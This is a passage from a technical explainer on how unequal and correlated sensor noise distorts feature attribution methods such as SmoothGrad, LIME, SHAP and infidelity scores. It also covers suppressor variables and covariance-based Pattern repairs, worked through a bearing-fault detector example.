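Training on noisy inputs penalises each feature's squared slope in proportion to that feature's noise variance. Changing a channel's units doesn't change the penalty, because the units cancel when, for example, a slope per g is multiplied by noise measured in g. If two features would reduce the error equally well, training favours a steeper slope on the less noisy one.

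For a linear model, the slopes are the weights and the expansion leaves nothing out, so the result is exact for noise of any size. The penalty for the two accelerometers is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂², the noise part of the error formula above. The 4-to-1 weights are therefore a special case of Bishop's result with unequal variances.

Bishop's result is for training in which each example gets fresh noise every time the network sees it, but a real sensor's error is fixed once the reading has been recorded. The two have the same average effect when the data set is very large, as in Bishop's analysis. With a small data set, a flexible network may instead fit the particular errors in the recordings, and its slopes on a noisy channel could then be steep.

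The penalty formula also requires the noise to be small compared with the distance over which the function bends, as *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (2019) points out for a more general version of the penalty. A fault that occurs exactly when z exceeds 0 breaks this condition, because the true rule is infinitely steep at z = 0. Larger noise still flattens the model, even though the formula no longer applies. We can calculate the best model directly if z and the noise are normally distributed and z has variance 1. At x = 0, its predicted probability of a fault rises by about 4 per unit of x when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but by only 0.28 when the standard deviation is 1.

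### Studies of importance under measurement error

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how noisy inputs affect attribution scores. McCoy and colleagues report that modern statistical learning has typically ignored measurement error in the inputs. They cite 2021 work by Jiang and colleagues on how this error affects variable importance in random forests.

The broadest recent test is *Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error*, which simulated regression and classification tasks with four kinds of input error. It compared generalized linear models, support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost (a method that builds decision trees one after another) and neural networks, tuning each model separately for each data set. Measurement error generally made predictions worse and could substantially change the permutation importance and rank of highly predictive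 features. These effects depended on the model and the kind of error.

The reliability ratio applies only to "classical" error, in which readings scatter around the true value. In Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one, for example when a plant records the average temperature of a hall as the temperature of every motor in it. The best linear slope on such a feature doesn't shrink, as long as the scatter is independent of the recorded value.

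Real sensor data gave a milder result. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Sensor Network Metrology* (September 2026), Vedurmudi, Sarwar and colleagues trained tree-based models to estimate ozone levels in Helsinki from weather and air-quality sensors. They added noise to the training data, first at levels based on manufacturers' specifications and then at higher levels, and computed SHAP scores each time. As the noise increased, the overall ranking of features stayed fairly stable, but the scores for individual predictions varied more. Temperature and wind had the highest scores and the largest increase in variability. XGBoost's scores were more sensitive to the noise than those of bagged trees, which are trained separately and averaged.

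The stable ranking is consistent with the worked examples, because added noise matters little when the true quantity varies much more than the noise does. If outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 9 °C and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the reliability ratio is 0.999. Making the error ten times larger lowers the ratio only to 0.9. Much smaller errors matter for a bearing thermocouple if its readings are used to detect a rise of half a degree.

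### The model's inputs and the causes of the fault

In the bearing example, a correct attribution describes the fitted model. It does not describe what *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls population importance, which depends only on how the data arise. If the current clamp starts giving readings unrelated to the machine, the model's mean squared error will rise from 0.26 to 0.96. If the load rises by one unit while the thermocouple's reading stays the same, the predicted fault score will rise by 0.59. An engineer can use both facts to decide which sensor needs a spare, but she would be wrong to conclude that load drives the fault score, because only the bearing's temperature does.

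Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that business researchers increasingly use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data. Hooker and Mentch's simulation showed that correlated features make such conclusions risky even with perfect sensors. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports similar ranking errors for data from a simple linear system.

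To learn about the quantities themselves, the engineer needs to know how noisy the sensors were, and the recordings may not contain this information. A fitted slope of 0.5 could mean a true slope of 0.5 and a perfect sensor, or a true slope of 1 and a reliability ratio of 0.5. McCoy and colleagues explain that ordinary data are not enough to distinguish such cases if the true values and all the errors follow bell curves with unknown variances. They suggest estimating the noise variance from a separate calibration data set or from repeated measurements close together in time. The engineer could also mount a second thermocouple of the same type beside the first. If their errors are independent, the noise variance of each is half the variance of the difference between their readings.

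Suppose she finds that the noise variance is 1. Subtracting it from the thermocouple's total variance of 2 changes the equation 2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 into w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. The solution is now w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which correctly gives all the weight to temperature. For more flexible models, McCoy and colleagues adapted Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that sums many small decision trees. Their version estimates the true inputs along with the trees, but it also requires a known noise variance.

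The corrected weights describe the bearing, not the installed detector. She shouldn't replace the detector with them, because on the noisy readings they would give a mean squared error of 1, nearly four times the detector's 0.26.

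## The assumption that every input is equally noisy

The engineer had to know how noisy her thermocouple was before she could correct the model's weights. She also has to consider noise levels when she explains the installed detector, because some attribution methods add artificial noise to the inputs and record how the output responds. These methods usually add independent noise with the same variance σ² to every feature, so the noise covariance is σ²I, a matrix with σ² in every diagonal cell and zeros elsewhere. Assuming equal noise is fairly reasonable for the pixels of a photograph, which share a unit and come from one camera, but much less so for a motor with accelerometers, current clamps and thermocouples.

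### A single noise level for all features

The best-known method of this kind is SmoothGrad. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that gradient maps of image classifiers look speckled. The slope for a single pixel could change sharply when they altered a picture too slightly for anyone to see. They therefore averaged the gradients over n noisy copies of the picture:

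SG(x) = [∇f(x + ξ₁) + … + ∇f(x + ξₙ)] / n

Each ξ is a list of independent errors, one per pixel, all drawn from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, the team preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the difference between the picture's highest and lowest values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They add that the ideal σ depends on the picture.

This recipe fails on raw sensor data. If a window contains accelerations between −2 and 2 g and temperatures near 60 °C, its range is 62, and 10% of that is 6.2. The noisy copies then have typical errors of 6.2 °C on the thermocouple and 6.2 g on the accelerometer, which is enough to hide a vibration signal that spans only 4 g.

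Later work has adjusted σ but kept a single value for all features. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues tune σ separately for each picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses σ²I, with σ at 5% to 20% of the range. *SAM* (2020) reports that SmoothGrad maps changed considerably when σ moved from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, although they changed less for robust versions of the same networks.

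LIME, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs on altered inputs, has a different default for tables of numbers. According to its documentation, LIME draws a value from a standard normal distribution for each numerical feature, then scales and shifts it by that feature's standard deviation and mean in the training data. It perturbs thermocouple readings with a standard deviation of 9 °C by about 9 °C, and accelerometer readings by a fraction of a g.

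By default, the software also replaces each numerical value with the quarter of the training data it falls in, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describe. It picks a random quarter for each feature independently and converts it back into a number before querying the model.

LIME's default therefore avoids the problem with units. But it still treats the features as independent, and it scales perturbations to each feature's spread rather than its noise. If the thermometer's error is 0.3 °C, a perturbation of 9 °C is thirty times too large to represent it.

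### Output variance and a reversed ranking

To see what the noise level does to a ranking, suppose that the readings x pick up small errors ξ with mean zero and noise covariance Σ. Let g be the model's gradient at x. For small errors, the output changes by about g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + …, and the variance of this sum is the average of its square. Squaring it produces a term gᵢgⱼξᵢξⱼ for every pair of features, and the average of ξᵢξⱼ is the covariance Σᵢⱼ. Adding up the terms gives

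Var(f) ≈ gᵀΣg

The right-hand side is the sum of gᵢgⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs (i, j). If the errors are independent, only the terms with i = j remain, so feature i contributes gᵢ²σᵢ². Dividing this by the total gives the feature's share, which is its first-order Sobol index when only the noise varies.

Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1. The table compares equal noise with real noise whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1.

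| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 1 | |
| Variance from equal noise (σ = 1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Share | 90% | 10% | |
| Variance from real noise (σ = 0.1 and 1) | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Share | 8% | 92% | |

Assuming equal noise gives shares of 90% and 10% at any noise level, because σ² cancels. Halving the second sensor's noise would lower the output variance from 1.09 to 0.34, whereas halving the first sensor's noise would lower it only to 1.02. An engineer who relied on the equal-noise shares to make predictions steadier would improve the first sensor.

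Unequal noise doesn't always reverse the ranking, because training reduces the model's slopes on noisy features. The two accelerometers that measured the same vibration had weights of 0.667 and 0.167 and noise variances of 0.25 and 1, so their noise adds 0.111 and 0.028 to the output variance. The less noisy sensor therefore contributes 80% of the output noise variance, compared with 94% if both were equally noisy. A reversal is more likely if the sensors measure different quantities, or if one of them has become noisier since training.

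Correlated noise adds cross terms to the output variance. If the errors in the table have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, and the cross terms add 2 × 3 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.48, for a total of 1.57. With a correlation of −0.8, the errors partly cancel and the total is 0.61, so replacing the first sensor with a perfect one would raise the output variance to 1.

When noise is correlated across features, each feature's share is hard to interpret because each cross term belongs to two features. Fel and colleagues use a Sobol decomposition, which assumes independent inputs. They meet this assumption by drawing the mask for each image region independently, but someone studying real sensor noise can't choose how it is correlated.

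### Noise in a test of explanations

The same assumption can affect how researchers grade explanations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure called infidelity. It takes a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores φ predict:

INFD(φ) = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

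Lower values are better. The definition leaves the distribution of I to the user, as does *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). One option Yeh and colleagues suggest is to move the input to a baseline with added Gaussian noise, written as N(0, σ²), with one variance for all features.

We can compare two explanations of the linear model with slopes 3 and 1, one that reports only the first slope and one that reports only the second. If the perturbation I is pure noise with covariance Σ, the infidelity of an explanation φ is (φ − g)ᵀΣ(φ − g), where g is the vector of the model's slopes.

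| Explanation | Infidelity, equal noise (σ = 1) | Infidelity, real noise (σ = 0.1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 0.09 |

(3, 0) is nine times better with equal noise but eleven times worse with the real noise. The full gradient (3, 1) has an infidelity of zero in both cases because the model is linear. For a nonlinear model, Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation itself depends on the average products of the perturbations, which are the entries of Σ when the noise has zero mean.

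Their experiments also show how much the choice of perturbation matters. On images of handwritten digits, an explanation they had optimised for the noisy baseline had an infidelity of 0.51 under that noise, compared with 4.12 for the plain gradient and 1.52 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Under the perturbations that correspond to Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

### A stress test on a wireless sensor network

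Stress tests of sensor models often add equal noise to every input too. In *FlowerSec*, Alhomoud, Alharbi and Altorkmani (2026) built a detector for attacks on networks of battery-powered wireless sensors. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on a public data set of 374,661 records, covering normal traffic and four kinds of attack. One version used 16 features, and the other used only the eight with the highest average SHAP scores.

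The team scaled each feature by its interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. They then added Gaussian noise at levels from 5% to 30% to all the scaled features in the test set. The table gives the F1-score averaged over the five classes.

| Noise level | 16 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9667 | 0.9494 |
| 5% | 0.4605 | 0.5215 |
| 30% | 0.4496 | 0.5189 |

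The larger model performs slightly better on clean data but worse on noisy data. Alhomoud and colleagues conclude that the eight discarded features become "active distractors" when sensors degrade.

That conclusion depends on the discarded features being noisy in practice. The inputs are routing and energy metrics rather than physical readings, and a message count, for example, has no Gaussian error. The team acknowledges that the noise also altered a yes-or-no flag that records whether a node leads its cluster. A realistic noise covariance would have zeros for such features. Equal noise also puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because every extra feature it responds to adds a term gᵢ²σᵢ² to the output variance, even if that feature is noiseless in the real network.

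Almost all of the drop in scores occurs by 5% noise, and six times as much noise lowers them by only another 0.01 or less. This may be because the trees split some features right next to a common value, such as zero, so that even a tiny error sends a record down the wrong branch. If so, the test would mostly measure dependence on exact values. The team calls it a worst-case test. They did not retrain the models with noise and had no physical network on which to measure how the features degrade in practice.

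### SmoothGrad explains a blurred model

For SmoothGrad, the choice of noise determines which function the scores describe. The function f_Σ(x) = E[f(x + ξ)] is a blurred copy of the model, giving its average output when random errors ξ with covariance Σ are added to the input. For continuous models such as ordinary neural networks, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of f_Σ as the number of noisy copies grows. Yeh and colleagues likewise note that averaging a model's predictions over noisy inputs gives a new model whose gradient is the original model's SmoothGrad.

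Consider a detector whose output rises from 0 to 1 as a housing warms from 89.95 to 90.05 °C. At 89 °C its slope is zero. The blurred detector's slope at 89 °C depends on σ:

| σ | Slope of the blurred detector at 89 °C |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0 |
| 1 °C | 0.24 per degree |
| 5 °C | 0.08 per degree |

Each slope is correct for its own blurred copy. If the thermocouple's real error is 1 °C, the slope of 0.24 describes how the detector's average output over repeated noisy readings would change with temperature. The formula gᵀΣg wrongly predicts no output variance here because the unblurred slope is zero. An error of this size triggers the alarm about 16% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.13. SmoothGrad needs many noisy copies of the input in this example. Each copy has a 2.4% chance of landing on the steep part, so with 50 copies there is a 29% chance that none does and the score comes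 out as zero.

SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, although Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They write SmoothGrad as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and point out that the series has no separate smoothing term. But this series is the expansion of a Gaussian blur in powers of σ, so the higher derivatives do the smoothing. For example, the function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x), from the discussion of informative explanations, has slopes between −9 and 11. With a σ of only 0.001, the higher derivatives cancel the wiggle almost perfectly, and SmoothGrad gives 1.

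The equal-noise assumption doesn't affect SmoothGrad scores for a linear model, because its slopes are the same everywhere. For a curved model, noise in one feature can change the score of another. For example, the plain gradient of f = x₁ + x₂²·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 2, 1). The slope for x₃ is x₂², which averages 1 + σ₂² when the noise in x₂ has standard deviation σ₂. If the errors are independent, the SmoothGrad scores are therefore 1, 2 and 1 + σ₂². If σ₂ is 0.1, x₃ scores 1.01 and x₂ ranks first. If σ₂ is 2, x₃ scores 5 and ranks first, even if its own readings are perfect. If the errors of x₂ and x₃ are correlated, the score of x₂ also changes, by twice their covariance.

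Nothing in the mathematics requires equal noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that for any invertible Σ the expected SmoothGrad scores are

Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. A simplified version of LIME, which perturbs inputs with the same noise and fits an unweighted linear function, has the same expected scores. This is useful to an outsider, who can estimate the covariances from queries without access to any gradients. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless assume σ²I in their general setting and call it "a standard choice in practice".

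### Why standardising doesn't help

People who work with mixed sensors usually standardise the features first by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every feature then has a variance of 1, and a perturbation of 0.1 means a tenth of the feature's original standard deviation, whatever its unit. This solves the problem of the 6.2 g errors, but it equalises the combined variance of signal and noise, so the amount of noise can still differ between features.

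If noise makes up 5% of the variance of one standardised channel and 50% of the variance of another, their noise standard deviations are √0.05 ≈ 0.22 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. When the model's slopes on the two channels are equal, the noisier channel causes 91% of the output noise, but perturbing both channels equally would put its share at 50%. In general, the noise variance of a standardised feature is one minus its reliability ratio, so standardising equalises the noise only when all the sensors are equally reliable. Scaling by the interquartile range has the same weakness.

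The result also depends on which recordings the engineer uses. A thermocouple with an error of 0.5 °C has a standardised noise of 0.05 if its readings have a standard deviation of 10 °C across all loads. If she standardises on recordings from a single load, where the standard deviation is 1 °C, its standardised noise is 0.5.

She can make the noise variances equal by dividing each feature by the standard deviation of its noise instead. In the example with slopes of 3 and 1, the new slopes are 0.3 and 1 per typical error, and equal perturbations give the correct shares of 8% and 92%. She needs to know the noise levels to do this, and the rescaling doesn't remove correlations between the errors.

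### Averaging and differencing

Features can be unequally noisy even if they all come from one sensor. Suppose each reading has an independent error with variance σ². The sum of n readings has a noise variance of nσ². The average has a noise variance of σ²/n, because dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The difference between two readings has a noise variance of 2σ², because the variances of independent errors add even when the readings are subtracted.

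| Feature | Noise variance (σ² = 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 1 |
| Average of 16 readings | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two readings | 2 | 1.41 |

If a model uses all three features, the noise variances of its inputs span a 32-fold range, all from a single accelerometer. The features' errors are also correlated. Two successive differences share a reading, which enters them with opposite signs, so their errors have a correlation of −0.5. If each feature is a weighted sum of readings, the noise covariance of the features is AΣAᵀ, where A is the matrix of weights and Σ is the noise covariance of the readings.

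These rules change if a sensor's errors are correlated over time. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the average of 16 readings has a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 0.0625, and averaging more readings cannot bring it below 0.2. Differencing then works better than the table shows. If two successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a noise variance of only 0.4, and any constant bias cancels out.

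### Estimating and using the noise covariance

The most direct way to estimate Σ is to measure the same thing repeatedly. The engineer keeps the machine in one state and records all the channels simultaneously m times. She subtracts each channel's average, multiplies the deviations of every pair of channels, adds up the products over the m recordings and divides by m − 1. If she records the channels on different days, she can estimate the variances but not the covariances. If the errors are normally distributed, 51 independent repeats estimate each variance with a standard error of about 20%, and 201 repeats reduce this to about 10%.

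Vibration is never constant, so accelerometers need a different approach. On a healthy motor, she can align the recordings by shaft angle and subtract the average signal over a turn. The remainder contains both sensor noise and real vibration that varies from turn to turn. Whether that vibration counts as noise depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

Reference inputs, such as a water bath at a known temperature or a calibrated shaker, also reveal constant bias, which repeated readings alone can't show. If the errors grow with the reading, she needs to estimate them separately at several levels. But a laboratory reference doesn't capture noise from the plant, such as shaking from a nearby pump. She can measure that noise by recording with the motor stopped and everything else running.

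The full covariance for the 7,168 readings in a window has about 25.7 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred recordings, so she has to assume some structure. If the noise is white and its level doesn't change during the window, she needs only seven variances and 21 covariances between channels. Otherwise she can add a covariance for each time lag until the correlation becomes negligible.

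Once she has Σ, she can compute gᵀΣg for a prediction and see which sensors contribute most to its uncertainty. She can also use Σ in place of σ²I in SmoothGrad, infidelity or a stress test. To generate errors with the right covariance, software factors Σ into a table L times its transpose and multiplies a list of independent errors with variance 1 by L. If she adds such errors to a few hundred copies of a window and the variance of the outputs is far from gᵀΣg, as it would be near the 90 °C threshold, the noise is too large for the linear approximation and she should rely on the simulation.

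The recorded window already contains an error, so noisy copies of it scatter around the true values with covariance 2Σ, not Σ. A stress test that adds realistic noise to real recordings is therefore somewhat too harsh.

### Sensitivity per unit

Equal perturbations can still be the right choice when the question is how much the output changes per degree, since the answer doesn't depend on how noisy the thermocouple is. If the engineer wants to compare the effect of a one-degree rise at two housings, she should change both temperatures by one degree, even if one thermocouple is ten times noisier than the other.

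Past noise can also predict future errors poorly. A thermocouple with very little noise would get tiny perturbations under the measured Σ and look harmless, but it might drift by ten degrees next year.

If she compares slopes per unit, she has to state the units, because changing them rescales the slopes. Suppose the slopes are 3 per g for the accelerometer and 1 per degree Celsius for the thermocouple. Expressing temperature in tens of degrees raises the second slope to 10 and puts the thermocouple first. Two thermocouples, or two pixels, already share a unit. To rank an accelerometer against a thermocouple, someone has to decide how many degrees to compare with one g, and the answer depends on whether they care about typical noise, normal operating variation or a particular fault.

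## Channels that carry only noise

When two sensors pick up the same disturbance, a model can use one to clean the other. Suppose one accelerometer sits on a bearing housing and records the vibration s from a crack plus the shaking d from a pump nearby. A second accelerometer sits on the floor and records only the pump:

- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d

The perfect model for estimating s is x₁ − x₂. Its two weights are equal in size, although the floor sensor's readings are unrelated to the crack. An engineer who saw the floor sensor's high score might conclude that the detector was faulty, even though no detector could do better.

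Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the target that improves predictions by helping to cancel noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which cites work on suppressors from as early as 1941, explains them in terms of colliders, which are variables with two or more causes. Here x₁ is a collider because both the crack and the pump affect it. The crack and the pump are independent, but once we know x₁, each becomes informative about the other. If x₁ reads 3, a floor reading of 3 means that none of the vibration comes from the crack, and a floor reading of 0 means that all of it does.

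Stefan Haufe and several co-authors raised the problem for brain recordings in 2014. In that field, the weights of a linear model trained to predict what a person is doing or perceiving can be mistaken for a map of the brain regions involved. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region but also needs a noise probe in an unaffected region. A map of its weights would highlight both regions. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, a study that predicted reaction times from light shone through the scalp, gives the same warning about its own weights.

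Inputs other than sensors can also be suppressors. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

### Weights when the cancellation is imperfect

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case in which some noise always remains. The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is y plus noise with variance s₁², and the second is only noise, with variance s₂². The two noises follow bell curves and have a correlation of c. The best classifier answers +1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with

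w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The term c·(s₁/s₂)·x₂ is the best estimate of the noise in x₁ from x₂ alone, and the classifier subtracts it from x₁.

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is wrong 13% of the time, one that uses x₂ alone is wrong half the time, and one that uses both is wrong 3% of the time.

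The noise channel can even have the higher weight, because a sensor that picks up the disturbance only faintly needs a large weight to cancel it. For example, if the variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8, the weights are 0.44 and 0.90.

Permutation importance ranks the two features of the first example more sensibly. With squared error as the loss, the importance is 1.91 for x₁ and 0.51 for x₂. Shuffling either feature stops the noise from cancelling, which adds 0.51 to the error. Shuffling x₁ also destroys its covariance with the target, which adds 2w₁, or 1.41.

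### Which methods credit the noise channel

Wilming and colleagues derive the scores that popular methods give in this model, and most are non-zero for the noise channel. The gradient is the weight, −0.71, and LIME's slopes are roughly proportional to it. The Integrated Gradients score is zero only if the channel's reading equals the baseline.

Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would flip the decision, also involve the noise channel. For the input (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.51, 0.50). If +1 means "cracked", an operator could help clear the alarm by shaking the floor sensor, but the bearing would still be cracked.

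Two of the methods that give the noise channel zero, M-plots and FIRM, use the average output among real examples with a given value of x₂. An M-plot shows these averages as a curve, and FIRM measures how much they vary. The average is the same for every value of x₂ because when x₂ is high, the noise in x₁ tends to be high too, and the classifier subtracts it. Both methods need data as well as the model.

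The Shapley value of a channel that carries only noise depends on how we define the worth of a set of features, and there are several ways to do so. Suppose s and d in the pump example are both normally distributed with variance 1, and the sensors read x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so the output is 2. The first two rows of the table give Shapley values for this output, and the last two give them for how well the model predicts s overall.

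| What a set of features is worth | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, marginal replacement | 3 | −1 |
| Expected output, conditional replacement | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance explained after retraining | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sum of weight × covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |

Marginal replacement ignores the other readings, so each feature's score is its own term in x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a score of −1. Conditional replacement takes the other readings into account. If we know only that x₂ is 1, we expect x₁ to be 1 as well, so the expected output stays at zero and x₂ adds nothing when it comes first. If we know only that x₁ is 3, we expect half of it to be the pump, so the expected output is 1.5. Adding x₂ then raises the output to 2, an increase of 0.5. The average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, so the noise channel's score is negative under marginal replacement and positive under conditional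 replacement.

In the third row, a model with x₁ alone explains half the variance and a model with both features explains all of it, so the noise channel still gets credit. Only the rule in the last row gives it zero, because that rule multiplies each feature's weight by its covariance with the target, which is zero for the noise channel.

### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors propose a test that any such score would fail. A method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are associated with the target. It may still give an associated feature a score of zero, so a method that gave every feature zero would pass.

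Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions without this property can't serve the purposes people usually want them for:

- **Diagnosis:** A doctor who sees a high score for a feature that she knows is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. Similarly, a high score for sex or race may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features.
- **Discovery:** A scientist may announce a link between a gene or brain region and a disease when the model only used it to remove noise.
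- **Intervention:** Changing a suppressor can change the model's output but has no effect on the real target.

They add that common tests of explanations don't catch the problem. These tests remove the highest-scoring features and check whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing a suppressor does lower accuracy, so a method that gives suppressors high scores passes the test.

One reply is that the model does use the noise channel, and a score is supposed to describe the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines attribution as dividing a prediction among the features and separates this from causal questions about what would happen if someone intervened. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) favour the association requirement but grant that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging.

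The reply is strongest when a sensor breaks. If x₂ in the 3% classifier sticks at zero, the error rate rises to 13%, the same as for a classifier that never had the channel. If x₂ instead emits random readings with its usual variance, the error rate rises to 19%, because the classifier subtracts noise that isn't in x₁. The plant therefore has good reason to keep a spare sensor, which it could infer from the permutation importance of 0.51 but not from a score of zero.

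The property also causes a problem when features interact. Each of the two staircase switches from the earlier example is unassociated with the light, so a method with the property would have to give both of them zero, even though together they determine whether the light is on. This is a problem for the argument about discovery, because Haufe and colleagues' example of a possible discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. If no single factor were associated with the disease, the property would rule out the scores that could reveal the interaction. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that in non-linear problems the information may lie only in dependencies between features, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

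### A louder pump and an unplugged sensor

Both sides can appeal to the case where the suppressor cancels the noise perfectly. The output x₁ − x₂ then equals s, so it is statistically independent of x₂. A year of recordings would show no relationship between the floor sensor and the detector's output. Haufe and colleagues use an equivalent example to question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" such a feature. They claim that intervening on the suppressor wouldn't even change the model's output.

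Their claim is correct if the intervention is to run the pump harder, because both readings rise by the same amount and their difference stays the same. It is wrong if the intervention is to unplug the floor sensor, because that changes x₂ but not x₁. A model that subtracts x₂ perfectly relies on the floor sensor to cancel the pump's effect.

To find out whether the pump causes false alarms, an engineer should therefore check whether the output is associated with x₂. The result here suggests that the pump doesn't cause them. The model's sensitivity to x₂ answers a different question, which is whether the x₂ cable must stay plugged in.

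The same distinction matters to an auditor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex is sensitive to the recorded sex, although its diagnoses may be independent of sex. Removing sex from the inputs would make the diagnoses less accurate and could introduce a difference between the sexes.

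The objection to crediting suppressors holds for scientific discovery and for anyone who hopes to change the target itself, because quieting the pump doesn't repair a bearing. For diagnosis, its validity depends on whether the concern is about the data or the detector.

### Covariance with the output

Haufe and his 2014 co-authors also proposed a repair, called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output.

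This works because, as in the earlier example of the thermocouple and the current clamp, the best linear model's output has the same covariance with each feature as the target does. (Otherwise a small change to that feature's weight would reduce the squared error.) In symbols,

Cov(xⱼ, f) = Cov(xⱼ, y)

for every feature. A suppressor is independent of the target, so the right-hand side is zero and its score is zero too. The left-hand side doesn't require the true targets. If the model has weights w and the table of variances and covariances of the features is Σₓ, the list of scores is Σₓw.

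In the classifier with weights 0.70 and −0.71, the features have variances of 1.8 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.506. The first score is 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91, and the second is 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for the first score leaves out the variance of the target and would give 0.20.)

The weights describe how to extract the signal from the readings, while the covariances describe how it appears in them. In the pump example, dividing the covariances by the variance of the output gives 1 and 0, which are exactly the amounts of s in x₁ and x₂. Brain researchers now use the method routinely. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used it to map which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder, and *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* explains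 that the weights reflect both relevance to the task and noise to be filtered out.

Pattern also avoids the distortion that unequal noise causes in weights. In the thermocouple example, the weight shifted to the clamp as the thermocouple's noise increased. The Pattern scores stay at 1 for the thermocouple and 0.8 for the clamp, because independent noise doesn't change a reading's covariance with the target.

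*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another repair, replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them before training. The scores depend on which of the many possible combinations are chosen. For the pump example with variances of 1, the combinations closest to the original features get weights of 0.89 and −0.45, so the noise channel still has half as much weight as the other in magnitude. If we instead keep x₂ and replace x₁ with x₁ − x₂, the noise channel's weight is zero, but only because the first feature now includes the floor sensor's reading.

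### Extending the repair to neural networks

The covariance argument applies to linear models. PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends it to neural networks layer by layer. For each unit, it estimates a pattern that describes how the unit's inputs vary with its output, then multiplies the weights by this pattern before passing the gradient back.

In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) tested attribution methods on a small network with one input that carried signal plus noise and another that carried only the same noise. The target rose with the signal up to 1 and then stayed flat. Integrated Gradients gave the noise channel a substantial score. PatternAttribution gave it almost nothing, but also gave the signal channel zero on the flat part, where the gradient vanishes. Averaging PatternAttribution's scores along a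 path from a baseline fixed both problems in this test.

PatternLocal, Gjølbye and colleagues' method, doesn't need access to the network's layers. It fits a linear function to the model around one input, as LIME does. It then weights real training examples by their closeness to the input and uses them to compute the covariance of each feature with the linear function's output. To get the scores, it divides these covariances by the variance of that output, plus a small constant for stability. It uses the fitted output instead of the true labels so that the scores depend on the model.

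Their main example has two independent signals and one disturbance:

- x₁ = s₁ + d
- x₂ = s₂ − d
- x₃ = d

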